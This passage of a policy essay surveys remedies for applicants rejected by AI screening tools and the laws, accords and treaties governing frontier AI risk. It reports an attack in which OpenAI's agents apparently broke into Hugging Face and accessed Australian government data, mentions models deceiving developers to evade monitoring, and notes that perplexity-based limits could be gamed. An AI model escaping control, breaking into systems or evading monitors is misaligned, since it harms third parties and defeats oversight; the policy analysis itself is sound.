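The employer might also argue that the tool had no influence because a manager made the decision. An October 2026 draft of Colorado's rules presumed influence if the manager saw the tool's output and decided the same way. The presumption applied even if the manager had interviewed every candidate (the National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus*, 2026), though the employer could rebut it with evidence. At a hearing that month, some speakers wanted the test to depend on how much the decision-maker had relied on the tool (The Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing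 Highlights Key Areas Of Debate*, 2026).

Within 30 days of rejecting her, the employer must describe the decision and the tool's part in it in plain language. If she asks, it must also give the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data the tool used. It can withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is doing so. But the act doesn't entitle her to know how the tool treated other applicants, so she can't find out whether it gives older people lower scores.

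If a bank had refused her a loan, she would get a better explanation. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give the specific main reasons for a refusal, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her dispute errors in her credit report. But even a clear reason, such as too many recent applications for credit, doesn't show how the lender treated other applicants.

She can ask the employer to correct false information, such as a wrong employment date, but the act doesn't require the employer to correct a score or prediction. This right doesn't help her if the model produces an unfair result from accurate facts. For example, she could be denied an interview because of a correct graduation date, as older candidates were in the tests by Bone and colleagues.

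She can then ask for a human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and must look at the underlying evidence instead of defaulting to the score. An employer that refuses because of cost must justify this with specific evidence, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

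The burden of offering reviews depends on how many people request one. At pymetrics, the models rejected roughly 1,000 applications for the average position. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take about 170 hours. If one in twenty rejected applicants asked, it would take about eight hours, which a large employer could hardly call unreasonable.

The review may come too late. The October draft gave employers 45 days to complete it, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). If the explanation takes 30 days and she replies at once, she could wait 75 days from her rejection, and somebody else will probably have the job by then.

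### Complaining to the authorities

If the employer never sends an explanation, she can complain to Colorado's attorney general but cannot sue over it herself. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). If the employer can still correct a violation, the attorney general must first give it 60 days to do so, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

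The legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the act would require 0.4 of a full-time post. The department says it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that this promise doesn't bind the state and that companies can't plan around it. He has a point, but the promise also means that the department probably won't punish a single missing explanation.

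Enforcement of Colorado's ADMT Act may also start late. The state adopted its rules on 19 November 2026, and xAI then had 28 days to ask a federal court to block the act. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

An applicant usually has 300 days to file a complaint about the discrimination itself with the EEOC. The agency could once have investigated whether the tool had a disparate impact on older applicants, but federal agencies have largely stopped investigating disparate impact.

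### What the federal government has withdrawn

The retreat began with an executive order and has since spread to the agencies' own rules:

- In April 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability.
- In September 2025 the EEOC moved to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. The people who had complained could still go to court.
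- In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.
- In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact by organisations that receive its funding.
- In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion against the 1978 hiring guidelines, and in October the EEOC moved to withdraw parts of them.

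The president's order does not repeal any statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, in 1991, so a rejected applicant can still sue under that theory. Lawyers at the firm Duane Morris make the same point in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, describing private claimants continuing to use the theory after the order.

Credit applicants are in a weaker position because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't mention disparate impact. Disparate-impact claims under the Act have rested largely on Regulation B and lower-court decisions, so it matters which version of the regulation applied when the lender refused credit. Mortgage applicants are in a stronger position because the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

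Supporters of the retreat argue that fear of disparate-impact claims pushes employers to hire by race so that their figures look right, which is itself discrimination. The worry is reasonable if an employer can't show that its test works and finds it easier to adjust the results. But the law lets employers keep a test with unequal results if it measures what the job needs. Without disparate-impact claims, people would have almost no remedy against a model that nobody meant to be unfair.

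Several states have moved the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if the effect is unintended. California and New Jersey have adopted rules that apply disparate impact to automated hiring tools. In July 2025, the attorney general of Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over claims that its lending model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Protection in the United States therefore increasingly depends on where an applicant lives or where the vendor is based.

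### Bringing a disparate-impact claim

The modern claim goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, decided in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs. These requirements kept out many Black workers and had no proven connection with doing the jobs well, and the Supreme Court held that they were unlawful even without any intent to discriminate. A claim under Title VII now goes through three steps:

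1. The applicant identifies a practice, such as a screening score, and shows that it causes a significant disparity.
2. The employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by proving that it refused an alternative that would serve its purpose with a smaller disparity.

The Denver applicant would have to use the separate law on age discrimination, which is less generous to claimants. An employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have also held that employees, but not applicants, can bring disparate-impact claims under that law.

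Most such claims probably fail at the first step because the applicant has only her own rejection as evidence, while the employer and the vendor hold everyone else's results. An employer may even win without the court deciding whether it used AI, as happened in two recent cases described in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026).

### Mobley v. Workday

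The most important American test of these rules is a lawsuit against Workday, a vendor of software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*). Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and got none of them. One rejection came within an hour of an application he sent at 12:55 a.m. (Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024)).

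Workday was not the plaintiff's prospective employer, so he first had to show that the law applied to it. In January 2024 the court dismissed his complaint because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency. He amended it, and in July the court accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because employers had allegedly delegated to it their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them" (Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*). The law firm Seyfarth notes that the court distinguished Workday from a spreadsheet, to which nobody delegates responsibility. The court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

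In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over, so that they could join his age claim as a group, or "collective". Workday objected that employers used its features differently and that applicants' qualifications varied. Lin replied in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that the applicants all shared the central question of whether Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact on people over 40.

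Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the relevant period, and speculated that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, according to Proskauer's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*. The judge said that widespread alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. But the order was preliminary, and Workday could ask her to break up the group after both sides had gathered more evidence.

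In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data secret because its lawyers had curated the data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. The rule lets companies get frank legal advice, but it also means that a vendor may know of a disparity while the people affected have to prove it without the vendor's data.

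On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin allowed applicants from outside California to bring claims under that state's employment law, even for jobs elsewhere. They had alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters, and that the scoring and rejections took place there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she held California could regulate conduct within its borders wherever the applicant lived, and that an agent could be liable for its own actions whether or not the employer was. Workday had argued that using California law made no sense when a Texan applied to a Texas employer for work in Texas.

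If the ruling stands, the Denver applicant might be able to use California law against a vendor based there, but she would still have to prove the disparity. The judge also allowed a claim that gaps in employment could serve as a proxy for illness, but dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. In July, the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age law (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

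The plaintiffs have since asked to represent classes of applicants, with subclasses by race, sex, age and disability. Their experts put the disparity in rejections of Black applicants at more than 18 standard deviations, according to Duane Morris. That practically rules out chance but doesn't show how large the disparity is. The bank in the earlier example, whose impact ratio was 0.95, would also reach 18 standard deviations if it had about 175,000 applicants in each group.

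Workday told ITPro that its tools consider only job qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions (*'The claims in the suit are false'*). On 10 November 2026, it asked the court not to let the applicants proceed as a group, arguing that they can't show the tools affected them in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

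### What a successful applicant can recover

An applicant who wins a disparate-impact case under Title VII can get lost pay and a court order changing the practice, but no damages for distress. The lost pay may be small because most applicants would not have got the job even if the screening had been fair. Suppose a fair tool would have left her among 200 equally good candidates for one job paying $50,000 a year. Her expected loss would be $250 a year, far less than a lawyer would cost.

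The dispute over group claims matters because thousands of people with small losses can share the cost of experts if they sue together, and an order against a vendor could fix the tool for all its customers. On their own, most of them would have no practical remedy even if their claims were valid.

Colorado's act also requires courts hearing cases under the state's discrimination law to divide fault between the developer and the deployer in proportion to their responsibility. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. This gives developers a reason to test their tools, and employers that deploy them a reason to ask for the results.

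### A duty to prevent or a duty to inform

Colorado first tried to prevent discrimination with a 2024 act that never took effect. The legislature postponed its start date from February to June 2026, then repealed it in May 2026.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Tell people about the tool |
| Before use | Risk programme and impact assessment | Public notice |
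| After a rejection | Reasons, correction and appeal | The tool's role, correction and review |
| If the company finds discrimination | Report it to the attorney general | No duty to report it |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026, arguing that designing a model is protected speech and that Colorado was forcing the company to build in the state's views on fairness. The US Justice Department joined the case, the first time it had done so against a state AI law, and the court suspended enforcement. The lawsuit was not the only reason for the change. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026), the new act largely follows a proposal from a working group that the governor had convened the previous autumn.

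A duty to prevent discrimination is better suited to cases that individuals can't see. A company can compare how its tool treats thousands of applicants, while each applicant sees only one result. The company can also fix the tool before it rejects anyone. But "reasonable care" is vague, so a cautious company might produce long assessments that change nothing. Nobody knows how well the 2024 act would have worked.

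A duty to inform is cheaper and easier to check, but it leaves most of the work of challenging a decision to people who have just been denied a job or a loan. If rejection notices name the tool's developer, applicants to different employers may discover that the same tool was used to reject them all, as Kyle Behm eventually did, and could then bring a case like Mobley's. But this works only as long as the law lets them challenge unequal results, so disclosure is a poor substitute for a rule against discrimination.

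### Whether employers obeyed New York City's audit law

New York City took a third approach, requiring employers to measure bias and publish the results. Its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit with impact ratios by sex and race, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten working days before using it. The law sets no passing score, and because the audit doesn't have to cover age, it could miss the bias against the Denver applicant.

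Few employers appear to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 reports and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no report therefore isn't necessarily breaking the law. It might use no such tool, or might have decided that its tool doesn't count.

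New York City did little to check whether employers were complying with the law. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline went to the wrong place. The small number of complaints therefore does not show that employers obeyed the law.

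Colorado's act could fail in the same way, since it also relies partly on complaints and lets companies judge whether their tools are covered. Its presumption about managers who agree with a score would help, and so would checks on companies that nobody has complained about.

### The European right and the SCHUFA judgment

European data-protection law lets people challenge some automated decisions without having to prove discrimination. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

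The obvious way around Article 22 is to have a person approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores. A person who had failed to get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the decisions.

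The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower might be left without legal protection, since the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA could say it hadn't made a decision. The reasoning that made Workday a possible agent is similar, in that a company can't escape responsibility just because another organisation sends the rejection.

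In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of a customer whom an Austrian phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of how the system had actually used her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. If the scoring company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

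A European applicant can also complain to a data-protection authority without paying for a lawyer, and can seek compensation in court for any damage. The right's main weakness is that it concerns only one person's data. A full explanation of her score may not show that the model treats women or older people worse, so Europe also needs its discrimination laws and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

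### What protects university applicants

University applicants in the United States have less protection than job applicants. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans race discrimination by universities that receive federal money, as nearly all do, and Title IX bans much sex discrimination. But in 2001 the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. If a model like GRADE marked an applicant down because of past admissions patterns, the applicant would therefore have great difficulty winning a lawsuit.

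Colorado's act covers admissions, but it lets universities meet its requirements through their existing procedures for student records. Those procedures come from a federal privacy law that protects people who have attended the institution, so the procedures may offer rejected applicants nothing unless the university extends them. Mondaq reports that the state's Department of Law has said the act does not apply to state and local governments, so it may not cover public universities.

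British applicants have stronger legal protection because the Equality Act 2010 bans indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact, in university admissions. An applicant can challenge a rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage, and the rule is unlawful unless the university can justify it. A program like the one at St George's could therefore be unlawful even if nobody had designed it to copy the staff's prejudices.

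In the EU, Article 22 could cover an admissions score under the reasoning in SCHUFA, but only if the university relied heavily on the score. The officers in the experiment by Lee, Alvero and colleagues apparently did not, so the rule might well not apply to a similar European university. An applicant there would then have to challenge the whole admissions decision, including the human judgement in it.

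## Applying rules to risks that cross borders

Rules for risks that cross borders have to change what companies and governments do before harm occurs, often for the benefit of people in other countries. A rejected applicant can go to court afterwards, but that would be no use after a nuclear war. A rule's effectiveness depends on whom it binds, what they must do, who checks, and what the checker has the power to stop.

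The table gives the answers as of early December 2026. The three American state laws deal with frontier models, the general-purpose models trained with the most computing power.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What they must do | Who checks | What the checker can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days | State emergency office and attorney general | Nothing directly; fines up to $1 million |
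| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same developers, if a model is built, deployed or running in New York | Much the same, but report within 72 hours | New state office and attorney general | Nothing directly; fines up to $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | The same developers | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Auditor, state emergency agency and attorney general | Fines up to $3 million; daily fines for operating unregistered |
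| White House accord | Six companies, by promise only | Set up internal controls and hire an auditor | The company's own auditor and board | Nothing from outside the company |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Protect rights and democracy when AI is used | National oversight bodies | Whatever national law allows |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |
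| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | Nothing beyond the existing laws of war | Nobody | Nothing |
| Paris Agreement | States that belong to it | Set climate targets and report emissions | Expert reviewers and a committee that cannot punish | Nothing |

Most of these instruments produce information, and none lets a public body stop the release of a dangerous model. The main exception elsewhere is the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission tell a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model.

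### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) puts most duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

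The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An AI model must have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The threshold of 50 people is low enough that the act covers many local disasters as well as global ones.

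*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed. The act therefore lets companies design their own precautions, but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies a way to check it.

SB 53's weak point is checking whether companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An early dispute fits that prediction. In February 2026 a watchdog group, not the state, accused OpenAI of breaking the act when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied.

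New York's version goes further in a few places. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has happened. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further reporting rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That power could matter a lot because the office could ask for better information without waiting for the legislature.

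Illinois adds an outside audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and that payment can't depend on the result. But the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. The act lists the subjects a framework must cover without setting a level of safety, so a company with vague commitments might pass more easily than one with strict commitments.

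Illinois also comes closest to requiring a licence. From January 2027, a large developer may not build, deploy or run a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts but includes nothing about the model's safety. A developer that operates without one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any fees it owes.

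The larger fines are small too. California can fine a company at most $1 million for one violation, and a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes that in about every 26 minutes. The publicity might hurt the company more than the fine.

### Why the attack on Hugging Face fell outside SB 53

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the July attack by OpenAI's agents was the first serious test of the California act, and that the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

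The definitions help explain that result. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if there are more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. An attack that breaks into another company but injures nobody can easily fall outside all of these definitions.

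The act's whistleblower chapter already uses a wider definition for stolen model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), one that includes thefts that damage only property. Using the same wording for loss of control would help, and this small change might well have covered the Hugging Face attack. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that after the attack, OpenAI itself asked California to require monitoring for such incidents during training and testing.

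California has meanwhile turned to older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how the company tested its models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

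The state is asking a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take away profits from the alleged misconduct, remedies that SB 53 can't provide. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 700 or so agents as one violation, each defendant would owe about $1.75 million, so the order would matter far more than the fine. No court has ruled on these claims yet, and a nuisance case is a slow and uncertain way to make safety rules.

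California nearly gained a direct power of this kind in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047. It would have banned the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the attorney general ask a court to enforce the ban. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, thinks the veto was a mistake. A business leaders' group now wants the federal government to have a similar power to halt catastrophically risky models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

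### How far a state law reaches

A state can reduce a risk on another continent if it can change what a developer does at home. California says in its complaint that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. If a judge made OpenAI isolate its tests better, those websites would be safer as well, although California has no authority in Australia.

A state can also regulate developers elsewhere by setting conditions on access to its market. The RAISE Act covers models that are developed, deployed or operating "in whole or in part" in New York, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. A developer could avoid the law by leaving New York, but few would give up so many customers to avoid publishing a safety framework. Once a developer has written a framework for one state, it has little reason to be less careful elsewhere, because it usually sells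 the same model everywhere.

State laws are hard to enforce against a foreign company with no office, assets or paying customers in the state. Such a company could publish an open-weight model that New Yorkers download, and New York would have no practical way to collect a fine. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity by only months, so state laws may delay the spread of a dangerous ability more than they prevent it.

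The US Constitution also bars states from unduly burdening trade between states. xAI used this argument against Colorado's 2024 act, which it said applied to any system that affected even one resident, wherever the system was built (National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* summarises the complaint). Colorado replaced the act before a court could decide. In 2023, however, the Supreme Court ruled that affecting farmers elsewhere was not enough reason to strike down California's rules on pork sold in the state. SB 53 looks fairly safe from this challenge when it regulates companies that build their models in California, but New York's claim to regulate a model just because it runs partly in the state is easier to attack.

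The Justice Department has a task force to challenge state AI regulations. The task force may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that federal rules already override it, according to a memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

Congress could settle the matter by pre-emption, in which a higher government's law displaces a lower government's. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, was introduced in July 2026. According to the office of Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, it would put federal duties on frontier developers and replace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois (quoted in Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Trahan has since begun rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI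 Laws*, 2026). The bill has not passed.

There is a good case for federal leadership here, since the harm can cross every state line. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who opposes broad pre-emption, would still leave catastrophic risks of this kind to the federal government. But a federal law can't improve on the state laws until Congress passes one.

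Under SB 53, California may pass an incident report to its own legislature, governor and agencies or to the federal government, but the act doesn't mention foreign governments. The reports are also exempt from the state's public-records law. If a Californian model broke into an Australian ministry's computers, Australia could not rely on SB 53 to learn about it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Each company promised four layers of control: safeguards during training and deployment, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should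 police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

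The companies choose and pay their auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could therefore both report success after very different tests. An auditor who finds a serious fault can tell the board, but only the company can delay the model.

State law could make the promises enforceable. If a company writes the accord's controls into its published framework, SB 53 requires it to follow them, and California can fine it if it doesn't. A company that advertised controls it didn't have could also face a deception claim like the one California is making about OpenAI's past safety statements. But companies may respond by promising less in public.

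In June the president ordered a separate, voluntary federal scheme for examining frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). In September campaigners asked him to publish the framework behind it, which they described as a confidential process (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Outsiders can hardly judge who checks what, or what happens after a bad result, while the framework is secret.

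### Bodies that inform and bodies that bind

The International AI Safety Report, the best-known international work on AI risk, summarises the evidence about general-purpose AI but does not recommend particular policies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contribute to it. Editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026.

The UN General Assembly created two more such bodies in August 2025. The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI report on the evidence without prescribing policy. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, so it can't examine some of the gravest risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

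Shared facts still help, because two rival governments are more likely to agree on a precaution if both accept the same account of the danger, and a small country can use the reports without paying for its own research. But none of these bodies can demand a company's test results, so they depend on what developers publish or choose to show them. This is one reason the incident reports that state laws require could be useful abroad.

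The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, for signature in September 2024. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. States that ratify it must make sure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, give people remedies, and consider whether some uses need a ban.

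The treaty's rules apply fully to public authorities and those acting for them, while each country decides how to deal with other companies. The treaty does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It could therefore help someone wrongly refused benefits by a welfare agency's software, but it does little about an AI attack on a nuclear command system.

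Other governments' declarations are not binding, and their emphasis has changed. The first AI summit, held in Britain in 2023, focused heavily on safety, while the New Delhi Declaration of 2026 stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", as MeriTalk reports. In New Delhi, the American delegation promoted "the rejection of global governance" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In September 2026, a G20 meeting in North Carolina produced a compact on AI that opens with productivity and economic growth (G20 Research Group, *The AI Prosperity Compact*, 2026). The G20's members, including China and Russia, also endorsed non-binding principles that advise against creating new regulators.

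### Weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Government experts have discussed them in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Their latest mandate was to work out elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. Even if the experts completed the elements, governments would still have to negotiate a text and ratify it.

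The group works by consensus, so one military power can block everyone else. The General Assembly votes by majority and backed further talks by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024, but its resolutions don't bind states. Supporters could write a treaty without the opponents, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might protect people from the armies of the states that signed it and shame some of the other states, without stopping an arms race among the great powers.

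Commitments on nuclear weapons are even less formal. Britain, France and the United States said in 2022 that humans would keep control of decisions to use them, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed the same principle in 2024. Russia joined neither statement. Nobody inspects compliance, and doing so would be harder than counting missile silos, because a state would have to open its most secret software to prove that a person still makes the decision.

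These promises are still useful, since governments have little to gain from letting a faulty program start a war. They would be more useful if they covered the warning systems that inform the decision.

### Emissions from data centres

The Paris Agreement counts greenhouse gas emissions in the country where they occur. If someone in Kenya uses a model powered by gas turbines in Mississippi, the emissions count toward the United States' total. Emissions from making the chips are counted where the factory and its power stations are, often in Taiwan, which is not a party to the agreement.

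Counting emissions by territory avoids double counting and matches what governments control. But the Paris Agreement sets no limit for data centres or any other industry, since each country chooses its own target. The United States left in January 2026, so Colossus 2's emissions no longer fall under any Paris target.

Disclosure rules fill part of the gap by applying to specific companies or buildings. The EU requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy and water use every year. Colossus 2 is nearly 1,900 times that size, but the rule doesn't cover it because it is outside the EU. California's SB 253, passed in 2023, applies to American companies that do business in the state and have revenue above $1 billion. From 2026 they must report their direct emissions and those from purchased electricity, and from 2027 they must also report those from their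 supply chains. Business groups have challenged the law in court.

The supply-chain rule matters for AI because many developers rent their computers. At Colossus 2, the owner would probably report the turbines' emissions as its own, while a tenant such as Anthropic would report its share as supply-chain emissions. Neither could then attribute all the emissions to the other. However, adding the two reports would count some emissions twice, and disclosure by itself doesn't require anyone to emit less.

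### Whether countries should agree on binding limits

Information and voluntary controls will not stop a developer that decides to take a risk, so some people want limits that apply to all developers. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an international body that would inspect the most powerful AI projects and could restrict them. It would be similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

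On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something more modest, an agreement among labs on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N pieces, it is:

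perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the first piece before seeing it, p₂ the probability it gave the second, and so on. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expects a limit based on perplexity to push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its attempts at tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a lab could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

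A model's perplexity depends on how it divides the text. Suppose two models give the same total probability to a page, but the second divides the page into twice as many pieces. If the first has a perplexity of 16, the second has a perplexity of √16, or 4, although they predict the page equally well. Measuring per character would fix this problem, but it would not answer Kaplan's objection that text prediction misses some abilities. That objection seems decisive against using perplexity alone. Tests for specific dangers, such as hacking, would be harder to agree on but closer to the limits' purpose.

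Compliance is also hard to verify. A lab could submit a weaker model for testing and keep its best one for internal use, so somebody would have to inspect the lab. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what its chips are being used for, and a lab can copy a finished model onto a few disks. Inspectors would also have more sites to watch as the computing needed for a given ability fell. If it fell threefold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take about a tenth as many in just over two years.

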